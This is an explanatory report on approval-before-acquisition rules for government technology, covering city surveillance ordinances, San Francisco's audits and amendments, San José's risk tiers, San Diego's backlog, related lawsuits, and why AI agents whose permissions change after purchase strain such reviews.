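# Approval before acquisition as a check on government use of AI agents

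## What is approval before acquisition, and why do AI agents test it?

Approval before acquisition is a rule that bars a government agency from obtaining a technology until a named body approves it or a required review is complete. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, the police need the city council's approval before they buy or use certain surveillance tools. Other governments require agencies to assess a system's likely effects first, and US federal agencies follow special purchasing rules when they buy artificial intelligence. Lawmakers wrote the older rules with cameras and drones in mind. Agencies are now buying AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools with limited human direction.

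### How an agency obtains technology

An ordinary purchase begins when someone in an agency wants a job done and lacks the means to do it. The agency issues a solicitation, often a request for proposals, which describes the need and invites vendors to bid. It scores the bids and signs a contract with the winner, a step called the award. Staff then start using the product, which is called deployment. When the contract ends, the agency renews it, finds another supplier or does without.

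A review can happen at any of these points, and American cities do it at different ones. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, most of them large or medium-sized. Some cities sent every contract to the council for a vote, while others let staff buy without a vote. One city required all employees to request an IT department review before buying software, but another let the police and the schools buy without requesting one. Three of the seven had added a separate AI review, which can cover the free and cheap tools that never pass through the purchasing office.

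After a federal agency awards a contract, an official must still grant an authorization to operate, the formal decision that an information system may go into service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, combines several checkpoints for its own AI. *AI strategies and compliance plan*, by GSA's chief AI officer (Whitman, 2025), describes an internal committee that reviews every AI request, including requests made before a purchase. Systems in regular use also need an authorization to operate and a new registration each year.

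The timing of approval matters because buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract, when they know least about the system. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not access AI systems behind a vendor's paywall until they signed, so any earlier review relied on documents and sales demonstrations. The usual IT criteria were security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software. Cities typically did not consider whether the system worked, since buyers assume that ordinary software does what its makers programmed it to do. Several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but only after harms appeared in use, and cities often did not renegotiate. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

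### Secret purchases and the case for acting early

Approval before acquisition originated in police purchases that elected officials did not know they had allowed. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes two cases in Seattle. In 2008 the city council authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million in federal counterterrorism money for training first responders. The authorization did not mention a drone, but the police spent about $82,500 of the money on one. Council members learned of it from the press in 2012, after a digital rights group had sued the federal aviation regulator for its records. In May 2012 the council voted unanimously to accept federal money for a wireless network with thirty cameras, which the police had said would watch port facilities and the shoreline. Some of the cameras went up in residential parts of downtown. Reporters then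 found that the network could also track anyone carrying a wi-fi device.

The mayor ended the drone programme, and the network never went live. In 2013 the council passed the first local ordinance in the country requiring departments to get council approval before acquiring surveillance equipment. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) launched a national campaign for such laws in 2016. *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, an undated case study of the campaign, counts 19 cities that have adopted them.

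One reason to require approval before a purchase, rather than only regulating use afterwards, is leverage. A vendor that still wants the sale has a reason to answer questions and accept conditions, and the vendors in the study by Johnson and colleagues did not volunteer basic facts about their systems unless asked. Crump would require approval even earlier, at the grant application. A council reviewing the application can still propose a different technology, but once the money has arrived it faces a yes-or-no vote on free equipment, which a city short of cash will be reluctant to turn down. Crump's case for this rests more on reasoning than on evidence, since none of the police departments in the three case studies had sought approval that early.

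Early review also gives the public notice, which can help the police as well as their critics. Seattle's drone weighed about two pounds, flew for ten minutes and was too loud to spy on anyone. The local ACLU was willing to accept it if rules governed its use. By then, though, the secrecy had made people so angry that they hardly considered the drone's merits, and in Crump's view the police had wrecked their own programme.

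Rejecting a system also costs less before it is installed than after. Seattle spent about $406,000 installing cameras in its parks, and the council had them taken down after an auditor found no evidence that they reduced crime. But the case also shows a limit of reviewing proposals, because the auditor could reach that finding only after a trial with real cameras.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues more broadly that any software an agency buys already contains decisions that the agency would otherwise have had to make and defend in the open. In 2002, for example, the US Department of Agriculture relied on a fraud-detection system for food stamps to disqualify several grocery stores that served Muslim East African communities. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in even dollars, but these stores' customers often lacked cars and shopped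 in groups, ordered meat by the dollar amount, and sometimes bought a whole goat. The system's designers had settled the policy question of whether one model of fraud should fit every community.

If the department had written that policy as a regulation, federal law would normally have required public notice and comment. Contracts are exempt, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge one. Mulligan and Bamberger call the resulting way of thinking a "procurement mindset" and want agencies to adopt a "policymaking" one, with expert deliberation, public participation and a record of the agency's reasons. If they are right, a check limited to price and security leaves out most of what the agency is deciding.

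### Who decides

The existing mechanisms differ most in who decides. Under a surveillance ordinance, the decision belongs to a city council, whose members are independent of the department and answer to voters but often have very little time or expertise. Under an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of an automated system's likely effects, the agency examines its own project. It knows the work better than any council could, but it also wants the project to go ahead. Federal purchasing rules leave the decision inside the executive branch, where the White House budget office sets terms that agencies across the government must follow when they buy.

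That last arrangement can reach many agencies at once, but the officials who run it are also trying to speed up adoption. GSA's plan responds to two budget office memoranda, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The mechanisms overlap in practice. For example, GSA's review committee is made up of the agency's own staff, who apply rules that the budget office wrote.

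### Four tests

Whoever decides, a check of this kind works only if the review is triggered, the decision-maker has accurate information and the power to refuse, and evading the review has consequences.

The trigger is the event that makes a review compulsory, such as a purchase, a grant application or a new use. If the trigger is too narrow, agencies can avoid review. Before the drone affair, Seattle's council had barred the use of certain funds for cameras in a park, and the police found other funds. The 2013 ordinance covered "equipment", which left out facial recognition because it is software. The police took facial recognition to the council anyway, perhaps because they had learned from the drone affair. Small purchases can also escape review. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues that purchases below a certain dollar amount were hard even to notice until after they were made.

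Approval before acquisition can fail for lack of accurate information, as it did in Seattle, where the police described a camera network but left out where the cameras would point. Often the agency itself does not have the information. In a survey that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed records requests about six algorithmic programs in use at 42 agencies, and only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and the details of its development. Disclosure alone is not enough either. Oakland's staff went to their council early and openly with a plan to link the city's surveillance feeds in a single centre, and the city went ahead after a two-minute council review. Three years later, when staff came back for more money, residents grasped what the centre could do and revolted. As Crump notes, written assessments help only where the obstacle is missing information,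 not a lack of comprehension or interest.

A review is an approval, rather than advice, if the reviewer can refuse the purchase. In some cities the IT department must approve a purchase, while in others the buyer may skip consulting it. New York City's 2020 surveillance law, which *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* includes in its count, requires the police to disclose information about their technologies, which is useful but gives nobody a veto.

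An approval rule can prevent evasion only if someone would notice it and the department would lose something by it. More than two years after Seattle passed its ordinance, the police had not asked the council to approve any acquisitions under it. Crump could not tell whether the law had deterred them from making acquisitions or whether they were using its exception for temporary use in criminal investigations. A lawyer at the local ACLU thought it had deterred them. A low number of applications proves little on its own, because perfect compliance and complete avoidance can look the same from outside.

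Crump chose her three cities because the press or an advocacy group had already exposed a purchase there. Her cases are therefore good evidence of how these checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often the checks fail.

### What an AI agent does in an office

Suppose a clerk in a city permit office asks an AI agent to deal with this month's lapsed food-stall permits. The agent searches the permit database, checks each holder's address against the business register, writes and emails each holder a reminder, logs it, and gives the clerk a list of the cases it could not resolve. The agent chose these steps itself to meet the goal the clerk gave it. A chatbot with no access to other software would draft a letter and leave the rest to the clerk. Conventional office automation would run the same script every time and might well stop at the first address in an unexpected format.

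Government offices use both scripts and agents, and people call both "bots". *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes the older kind of automation at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military. A team of trained employees there picks out routine, time-consuming processes and builds software bots to handle them. In September 2026, the agency's chief information officer said nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). That count does not show what any one bot may read, change or send, which a reviewer would need to know.

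In August 2026, GSA arranged discounted access for federal agencies to GARY, a product of the company CORAS, under OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals with technology vendors. *GSA Partners With CORAS to Expand Agentic AI Access Across Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that GARY takes a request in plain language and coordinates several specialized agents to produce "decision-ready outputs", with human review throughout. It can also build new applications for an agency within days, where development used to take six to twelve months. An agency that approves GARY is therefore also approving a way to build tools that do not yet exist. Another OneGov deal, described in Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says*, covers various agentic features from the software company ServiceNow.

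GSA's own agents have a narrower role. In the workflows Whitman describes, they compile regulatory references, validate inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers, but leave any action to an official.

How long such a limit lasts depends partly on staffing. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the people for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas still wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run unattended only on a network that the agency has analysed and keeps monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop at the same event. Neither was announcing a policy, but an agency can change how much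 human oversight its agents have without buying anything.

Agents are difficult to approve in advance because reviewers judge a product at one moment, while an agent's powers depend on settings that somebody chooses later. A reviewer might approve the permit agent on the understanding that it drafts letters and the clerk sends them. Months later, an administrator lets the agent send the letters itself, connects it to the payments system, or drops the clerk's sign-off because nobody has time to read the drafts. The agency has not bought or signed anything, so a rule that requires approval before acquisition does not apply. Mulligan and Bamberger saw an earlier form of the problem in machine-learning systems, whose policy implications "shift at design, configuration, and run time". Seattle's wireless network could already track people when the city bought it, and a council with better information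 could have found that out, but the most important fact about an agent may not exist yet when the council votes.

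## How does a city council approve surveillance technology?

San Francisco has one of the most detailed council procedures in the country. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed it in 2019 as Chapter 19B of the administrative code. A department that wants surveillance technology has to explain what the technology would do, propose rules for using it, and persuade the Board to pass those rules as an ordinance.

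### What the law covers

The San Francisco Administrative Code (2019) defines surveillance technology as software or a device "used, designed, or primarily intended to collect, retain, process, or share" certain kinds of information, including sound, images, location and biometric data. The information must be "specifically associated with, or capable of being associated with, any individual or group". Because the definition includes the word "used", a product that wasn't made for surveillance can fall under the law if a department uses it that way. The code's examples include licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, software that forecasts crime and tools for breaking into computers.

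The code then exempts 17 types of technology. Many are routine systems: office hardware, databases of ordinary business records, databases without surveillance data (such as payroll), cybersecurity systems, door-access controls, and controls for street lights, water and other infrastructure. Some are devices poorly suited to spying, such as staff radios and phones, handheld cameras that someone must operate and download by hand, and night-vision equipment that cannot record or transmit. Medical equipment, parking-ticket devices, and security systems for city vehicles and non-public buildings are also exempt. Three police exemptions cover recording systems in interview rooms and cells, dispatch and records systems, and early warning systems. The two newest exemptions cover information that residents volunteer to get a city service, and technology that already needs the Board's approval under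 state law.

The district attorney and the sheriff can also exempt themselves from the ordinance by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology for an investigation or prosecution and that compliance would interfere. Both are county officers under California law, and a city may not obstruct their investigations.

Facial recognition is banned rather than subject to approval. A department may still own a product that includes it if the manufacturer built the feature in, it cannot be deleted, and the department does not use it. Before buying such a product, staff must state in writing that they are not buying it for that feature.

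### From a purchase request to a vote

In San Francisco, the process starts before a department begins a technology purchase. Staff must certify to the city's contracting office (OCA) that they have answered a set of questions about whether the item is surveillance technology and whether an existing policy covers it, according to the Controller's Office's 2025 audit of the law, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*. The *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook* requires buyers of technology with a surveillance component to attach the completed set of questions to the contract or purchase request.

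If the Board has already passed a policy that covers the purchase and the planned use, the department can go ahead without another vote. So the Board mostly approves ways of using a technology, and one vote can cover many purchases. If no policy fits, the department writes two documents, with help from the staff of the city's Committee on Information Technology. An online questionnaire generates the first drafts.

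The surveillance impact report explains how the technology works, where the department might deploy it, what it costs and who might pay. It must also assess the effects on civil liberties, state whether an outside vendor will hold the data, and summarise other governments' experience with the technology. The use policy lists permitted and forbidden uses, the job titles of staff who may see the data, how long the department keeps it and which other agencies may receive it. The policy must also cover training, complaints, monitoring for misuse and penalties for violations.

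A panel of city employees reviews the paperwork for the technology committee. The committee then holds a public hearing and recommends that the Board adopt, change or reject the policy. The department must post both documents online at least 30 days before the first public meeting at which the Board considers them.

The Board's stated standard for approval is that the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil rights and liberties, and the technology will not discriminate or fall more heavily on particular groups. The code does not explain how to weigh, for example, solving more burglaries against filming everyone on a street, so supervisors must judge for themselves. The impact report does not have to include a test of the product. The Board can learn how a system performed in another city, but there may be little such evidence for a new product.

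The process can be slow. The technology committee reviewed the public works department's drone policy in July 2020, and the Board considered it in August 2021, according to San Francisco Public Works' *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2026). The policy came before the Board again in May 2026.

*Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors ordinance that created the chapter, also requires a department to attach an approved policy to any budget request for surveillance technology. The city's purchasers may not buy the technology until the Board has appropriated funds for it. The Board normally votes on grants of $100,000 or more, but for surveillance technology a department needs an approved policy for a grant of any size. These rules would catch a purchase like Seattle's police drone, at least if the department disclosed what it was buying.

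After approval, the department reports to the Board within a year and every two years after that. The reports describe how the department used the technology, any complaints and violations, and evidence of whether the technology worked. Each report comes with a resolution for the Board to accept it.

### What triggers approval

The national ACLU publishes a model bill for cities, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). Its triggers resemble San Francisco's, with a few important differences.

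| Event | ACLU model bill | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking funds | Applying for a grant, or soliciting or accepting state or federal money | Applying for a grant, or accepting state or federal money |
| Gifts | Soliciting or accepting donations, including equipment | Accepting donations, including equipment |
| Buying or borrowing | Acquiring or borrowing new technology, paid or free | The same |
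| New uses of old tools | A purpose or manner of use that the council has not approved, including data sharing | A purpose, manner of use or location that the policy does not specify |
| Inviting bids | Soliciting proposals | No separate trigger |
| Deals with outsiders | Agreements to acquire, share or use the technology or its data | Agreements to acquire, share or use the technology, or to receive data from it regularly |

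Both versions put the first decision at the grant application, as Crump wanted. They also treat free or borrowed devices like purchased ones. A rule that depended on spending would not cover a camera that a vendor lends to the police.

The requirement that councils approve new uses extends furthest beyond purchasing. If a policy allows traffic cameras to count cars, a department needs another vote before using the same cameras to follow a suspect, even if it buys nothing. But this only works if the original policy is specific. If the policy authorised cameras for "public safety", few later uses would count as new.

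San Francisco's rule on outside data is also important, because police can benefit from cameras they do not own. A department needs approval to arrange to receive footage regularly from a private network, but the code allows it to accept information from outsiders in other circumstances.

The model bill defines surveillance technology broadly. It covers anything "capable of" collecting or analysing information about particular people or groups, so nobody has to prove what a product was meant for. It exempts routine office equipment that will not be used for surveillance. An upgraded version of an approved technology counts as new if its capabilities differ significantly. Some upgrades would therefore go back to the council, but only if someone notices the difference and judges it significant.

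Tools that a city already owns are harder to regulate, because a strict rule could force a department to stop using a working system while it waits for approval. The ACLU accepts this risk in its proposal, which gives departments 120 days to start the approval process and requires them to stop using a tool if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the documents. A draft of San Francisco's ordinance included a similar rule, but the supervisors amended it so that departments could keep using their tools until the Board acted. A department that is content with its current tools therefore has little reason to hurry, and the auditors found 31 older technologies still without an approved policy.

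### Emergencies and lawsuits

San Francisco lets a department use surveillance technology temporarily without approval in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury (exigent use). The San Francisco Administrative Code requires the department to stop after seven days or when the emergency ends, whichever comes first. The department must send the Board a written report within 60 days of the start of the emergency. It must return any temporarily acquired equipment within seven days of the emergency's end, unless it gets approval to keep it, and generally may keep only data related to the emergency. This exception is narrower than the one in Seattle's 2013 ordinance for temporary use in criminal investigations. However, the department still decides whether an emergency exists, and the Board may learn of the use weeks after the department has returned the equipment.

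Anyone affected by a violation can sue the city, but only after describing the violation in writing and giving the city 30 days to fix it. The waiting period lets a department correct an honest mistake without paying for a lawsuit. It also lets a department break the rule, stop when somebody complains, and avoid court.

The 2019 ordinance provided for court orders but did not mention damages, so a resident who wins an order to switch off a camera has no payout to cover a lawyer's fees. This makes the award of legal fees very important. On 30 September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to repeal the award of fees and costs, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Dorsey said the provision encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits", according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The digital rights group EFF objected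 that the repeal would leave city agencies with no financial consequences for breaking the law.

The ACLU model is tougher. It has no waiting period, makes a knowing violation a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500, and requires the city to destroy data that a department collected unlawfully. Prosecutors could not use that data against anyone. The Sebastopol Municipal Code, from a small city north of San Francisco, includes a similar ban on using such data as evidence. Such a ban could deter police more than a fine, because it could weaken the cases they bought the technology to solve.

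### How San Francisco loosened its rules in 2024

In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which amended the city's Administrative Code to let the police acquire and use a new surveillance technology before submitting a policy for it, as long as they submit one within a year. They can then keep using the technology unless the Board of Supervisors passes an ordinance rejecting the policy. Other departments have to wait for the Board's approval.

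Under the legal text from the City and County of San Francisco (2024), the Board may not disapprove the policy until the police have used the technology for at least one year. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* quotes a member of the mayor's staff who had described this to the supervisors as a pilot period "to experiment".

A reasonable argument for a pilot is that the Board would learn more from a year of local results, as with Seattle's park cameras, than from a vendor's brochure. But by then the police will have trained staff and perhaps built cases on the technology, which makes it harder to reject. If the pilot ended automatically unless the Board renewed it, the Board would get the same evidence without that problem.

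Proposition E also exempted police public safety cameras and drones used in vehicle chases from Chapter 19B. The drones may use facial recognition. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, the chief of police decides on new cameras after a community meeting. The San Francisco Controller's Office acknowledged that the aim was to reduce paperwork and make the police more effective, but warned that exempting criminal justice departments undermines the protections Chapter 19B was meant to provide.

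The San Francisco Board of Supervisors made its own changes that December, by a vote of 10 to 0. *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) requires departments to write their own use policies, which the technology committee used to write. The committee still reviews a new policy, but changes to an existing one now go straight to the Board. A single report every two years replaced the annual report on each technology.

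The amendments also cut the number of items required in each report from eleven to five. Departments no longer have to report how often they shared data with outside agencies or what the technology cost that year, two facts the Board would want when deciding whether the benefits still outweigh the costs. But they must now give the date and place of every violation. The amendments also dropped the 180-day deadline for submitting policies on older technology. Instead, the committee must publish a count of the technologies still waiting for a policy every six months, including those the police are using under Proposition E.

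### Other cities' versions

After strong public opposition to its surveillance centre, Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of appointed volunteers, who review each impact report and use policy before the council votes. San Francisco's equivalent panel consists of city employees. Oakland's council can overrule the commission, but it no longer depends entirely on the department's account of its own proposal.

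San Diego has a similar board and a more demanding timetable. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments to hold a public meeting in every council district where they plan to use a technology. They must then send their documents to the board before inviting bids. If the board does not respond within 90 days, the department may go to the council without its advice.

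San Diego's council must also find that no effective alternative would cost less and do less harm to civil liberties. The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* recommends a similar test. This test is harder for a department to pass than a cost-benefit test. Cameras in a park, for example, might pass a cost-benefit test but fail this one if better lighting would prevent as much crime.

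San Diego's yearly report must list software updates and configuration changes, including the vendor's, that expanded or reduced what a technology can do. The guide tells departments that leaving this to the vendor is "no longer acceptable practice". The council then decides whether the use policy should stay in force. This is a rare attempt to follow a product as it changes, though the council could learn of an update a year after it arrived. The workload is also heavy for the part-time San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), which in July was still deciding the order in which to review 24 remaining technologies from about 11 departments.

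In 2017, Seattle replaced its 2013 surveillance law, which had left out software, with one that covers it. The council now votes on the surveillance impact report itself, which contains the department's rules for using the technology. A community working group adds its own assessment of the effects on civil liberties. The law applies to technology intended to observe or analyse identifiable people in ways likely to raise civil liberties concerns. This definition leaves more room for argument about what counts than San Francisco's list of data types does.

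New York City's disclosure law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, requires the police to publish a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before using a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police must consider the comments before publishing a final version. The council gets no vote, so to stop a purchase it would have to pass a new law or use its power over the budget.

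A disclosure law can still give earlier warning than an approval law with generous exceptions. Under New York's disclosure law, the public should see a policy three months before the police start using a new tool. San Francisco has an approval law, but Proposition E lets the police use a new tool for up to a year before they present a policy.

### San José's risk tiers

San José reviews more technology than San Francisco but sends much less of it to elected officials. Its Digital Privacy Office, part of the city administration, reviews every new technology purchase and data project, whether or not it involves surveillance. Staff who want to use personal information in a new way without buying anything must also file a request. The city's *San José Digital Privacy Manual* (2023) explains how the office sorts projects by risk.

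The office judges a project's risk by its data, its purpose, and how much notice and choice people get. Using anonymous data to improve a road junction is low risk, and the office can usually approve the project quickly. Using names and email addresses to deliver a service that people want is medium risk and requires a fuller review and sometimes public comment. Criminal records, health data, law enforcement purposes and collection without notice all suggest high risk. A high-risk project needs a full privacy assessment and a public comment period. If the project is city-wide, the office also goes out to meet communities that are unlikely to comment online.

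Only high-risk projects that no existing set of rules covers go on to the city manager's office and then to a council committee. The San Francisco Controller's Office describes the last stage instead as review by the full council, which did vote on licence plate readers in September 2022.

The office can refuse projects itself, although its manual describes outright rejection as rare. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* lists several refusals. One vendor offered to pay the city $10,000 to let it put tracking bands on schoolchildren, and another wanted to use cameras to identify and follow homeless people. A rule that applied only to city spending could have failed to cover the tracking bands, because the vendor would have paid the city.

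San Francisco's auditors recommended that the city consider sorting surveillance technologies by risk. Under Chapter 19B, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. San Francisco had assigned one full-time employee to administer the law, while San José's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee. Sorting by risk would let a small staff spend less time on park counters. It would also avoid the strange result that San Francisco's exemptions give some of the riskiest police tools less scrutiny than the counters.

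The case against tiers is that staff decide what the council sees. If the office rates a project too low, elected officials may never hear of it. San Francisco's original design, by contrast, required elected officials to approve anything the law covered. The tiers also measure privacy risk specifically, so software that collects little personal information but often makes mistakes could get a low rating. The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy* addresses some of this separately, with rules for how staff buy, configure and operate AI systems.

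A council may need to revisit a technology even after it has been rated high-risk. San José's police now run 474 licence plate cameras, and the council has had to tighten the limits on their data and use, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*. Opponents at the council meeting wanted the city to drop the vendor.

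## Have cities obeyed their surveillance ordinances, and what changed?

San Francisco and San Diego have only partly obeyed their surveillance ordinances, and opponents have sued Oakland over whether it has obeyed its own. The best evidence comes from San Francisco, where the law requires the city's Controller to audit compliance. The Controller's October 2025 audit found that the Board of Supervisors had approved 53 use policies by August 2024, but that 31 technologies in use since before the 2019 law still had no approved policy. The police owned 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

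### What the auditors checked

To check whether departments followed the approval procedure, the auditors examined one technology at each of 11 departments, chosen from the 22 with approved policies. To check whether departments reported on their tools afterwards, they examined one technology at each of 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021. In both samples, the auditors chose cases that were practical to examine instead of drawing them at random, so the results can't be generalized to the whole city.

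The counts of 53 and 31 cover the whole city, but the 31 comes from an inventory that departments fill in themselves, so the auditors could not have counted a tool that a department never declared. Because the auditors worked from documents and interviews, the audit is better evidence about paperwork than about what officers did with the equipment. The sampled policies and reports date from 2023 or earlier, before Proposition E loosened the rules for the police.

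Most departments had skipped some of the steps the ordinance required for approval. The auditors did not think this mattered much, because the Board's normal procedure for passing an ordinance already makes a proposal public and takes at least 30 days. The backlog of older tools is more serious. Departments were supposed to submit policies for these tools by December 2019. The city's technology committee called that date unachievable, granted 90 more days, and then stopped issuing formal extensions. The committee had received no extra money for the law and had one full-time employee to run the whole system. The Board did not adopt its first policy until July 2021.

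The district attorney had certified 26 surveillance technologies as exempt from the approval process, and the sheriff 22, on the ground that the required disclosures would help criminals avoid detection. As a result, the sheriff can use GPS tracking without a policy, while the probation departments need one. The auditors suggested that the district attorney and sheriff could file their plans and reports with the sensitive parts kept confidential, though the Board would have to amend the law first.

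Emergency use is the hardest part to check. The police had posted six reports of using technology without approval in an emergency, and two of them reached the Board late, one by 8 days and the other by 45. The department said that the first late report was also the first emergency report it had ever filed, and that for the second, staff had been unsure whether the law covered the incident. The auditors accepted these reasons. But they could only count reports that departments had posted on their websites, and nobody in the city keeps a central record of emergency uses, so the true number could be higher than six.

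### Punctual reports with little in them

All 12 annual reports in the sample arrived on time, but several were useless for their purpose, which was to let the Board judge whether a tool was worth its cost and its risk to privacy. The Fire Department's only statement about the effectiveness of its drones was "The technology has been used according to policy". The homelessness department called its cameras "effective in providing security for the safety of our shelter clients" but offered no data.

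The police report on ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, gave the number of alerts but not how many were right, so a San Francisco supervisor can't tell whether a rise means more shootings or more false alarms. San José published accuracy figures for its own gunshot detectors. Of 270 alerts there in 2023, 172 (64%) were real gunshots, 51 (19%) were false alarms, and the rest were duplicates or unknown. False alarms made up 42 of 129 alerts from late February to early July, but only 9 of 141 from then until December. With those figures, a council member can ask what changed in July and whether the improvement will last.

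A deadline is easy to enforce because anyone can check whether it was met. Judging what a department submitted takes time and access, and San Francisco had assigned nobody to do it, so departments were in effect checking their own work. In San José, the privacy office reported that it had reviewed access logs and accuracy data for the gunshot detectors and licence plate readers before confirming that the police had followed the rules.

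### The Board's response

The auditors addressed five of their six recommendations to the city administrator, who accepted all five and in September 2025 formally put the technology committee in charge of issuing guidance. By the end of September 2026, the committee was to tell departments that their reports should contain enough information to weigh benefits against costs.

The Board rejected the sixth recommendation, which was to amend the law so that the city could match oversight to the risk of each tool, as San José does. In its written reply, the Board conceded that tiers of oversight can be efficient. But it said that the technology committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats every surveillance technology as risky for the sake of equity and consistency across departments. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since the auditors were objecting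 to treating everything as risky. The reply did not mention the stronger objection, that tiers let staff decide what the Board sees.

The auditors marked the point as contested and promised to return to it in a future audit, which may not come soon. Mission Local (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Board voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among many other changes, requires the surveillance audit every five years instead of every year. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundant passages in the city's laws. The Board's clerk, who rarely comments on legislation, was among those who complained that the bill was too broad to follow. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had relied on Anthropic's Claude to understand the changes. She agreed with their substance but voted against the bill because of how the Board had handled it.

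Lee Hepner, who helped write the 2019 law as a legislative aide, objected to a five-year audit cycle in San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (2026). In five years, a department can lawfully delete the surveillance data, and the deadline for a lawsuit can pass, before an auditor looks. The longer cycle would add to an existing delay, since the audit published in October 2025 examined reports from 2022 and 2023.

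### What lawsuits have achieved

Residents can sue when a city does not enforce its own surveillance ordinance, but so far they have won little. The first lawsuit to test San Francisco's ordinance came from people who had joined the 2020 protests after the killing of George Floyd. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*, they alleged that the police had violated the ordinance by watching demonstrators in real time through a network of cameras, which a Union Square business association ran. The court threw the case out, and the plaintiffs lost again on appeal, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

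Brian Hofer, director of the nonprofit Secure Justice, brought most of the later suits. He was chairing Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission when he first sued the city in September 2021. The Oaklandside (2021) noted that this was an unusual step for a commission's chair, and that the suit could force the police to hand over records the commission had been requesting. Oakland's model depends on departments answering the volunteer commissioners candidly, and the commission's reviews cannot be well informed if its chair has to go to court for documents.

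Oakland settled a lawsuit in 2024 and promised that its police would follow a revised order on licence plate readers. In November 2025 Secure Justice sued again. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that the new petition alleges the police broke the order "from the first day it went into effect". The petition cites audit logs with millions of searches by outside agencies, and alleges that the police shared location data with federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids. Secure Justice also alleges that the police told the council that only ShotSpotter could provide gunshot detection, although they knew of other vendors. If that is true, the council approved a purchase on false information, and more procedure would not have fixed that. The city had not responded publicly to these claims when the group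 filed.

In June 2023 Secure Justice sent the San Francisco police a letter saying they had missed the deadlines for policies and impact reports, which started the 30-day period to comply. It sued in July 2024. The complaint lists 42 alleged violations, according to 48 Hills, and the auditors' count of 22 police tools without a policy supports at least part of the complaint. Secure Justice also alleges that officers evaded the ban on facial recognition by asking the Daly City police and a regional intelligence centre to run searches for them. The police had already admitted doing something similar six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, Biometric Update reported. The case was ongoing in autumn 2025. Supervisor Matt Dorsey's bill to stop people who win such suits from recovering their legal fees was still pending in July 2026.

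The data sharing shows how a department can unintentionally break an approved policy. In July 2025 it emerged that police in San Francisco and Oakland had shared plate-reader data with federal agencies. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cause may have been wrongly set permissions on Flock Safety's platform. The Board can forbid sharing in a use policy, but someone still has to set the software to match, and the ordinance doesn't require anyone outside the department to check the settings.

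### San Diego's backlog

San Diego struggled with the number of surveillance technologies its ordinance covered. In 2016 the city installed "smart streetlights" to save energy and study traffic, and the police used the cameras in them for investigations without telling the public. The resulting ordinance, passed in August 2022, gave departments one year to list their existing surveillance tools, hold community meetings and get the council's approval for each tool. KPBS reported that by late 2023 the city had listed more than 300 technologies that met the law's definition, including Google Maps and software for sending email newsletters.

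Only a handful of tools had won approval by January 2024, even though the council had already postponed the deadline by three years. The police had made the most progress, publishing reports on more than 70 tools and sending about two dozen to the volunteer advisory board. Other departments were far behind. Approval takes a lot of work, even for a newsletter program, because it requires a full round of meetings, documents and votes.

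In January 2024 San Diego's city council voted 6–2 to exempt whole categories of technology from its surveillance ordinance. Some of these exemptions were sensible, such as those for social media applications and everyday business software. Others covered tools that residents had good reason to worry about, including police databases, among them a regional network that US Customs and Border Protection can access, and fixed cameras that protect city property. At the meeting, Councilmember Raul Campillo added an exemption for software that the police use to analyse data the city has already approved or exempted. Council President Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted no, objected to "Software that supercharges the technology that has been approved".

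Elo-Rivera had a point, because a camera feed that officers watch live has different effects from the same feed with software that can search months of footage for one person. Under Campillo's amendment, the council reviews the camera but may never review the search tool. This exemption could be the most important one for AI, because much of what AI does for a police department is analyze data the department already holds.

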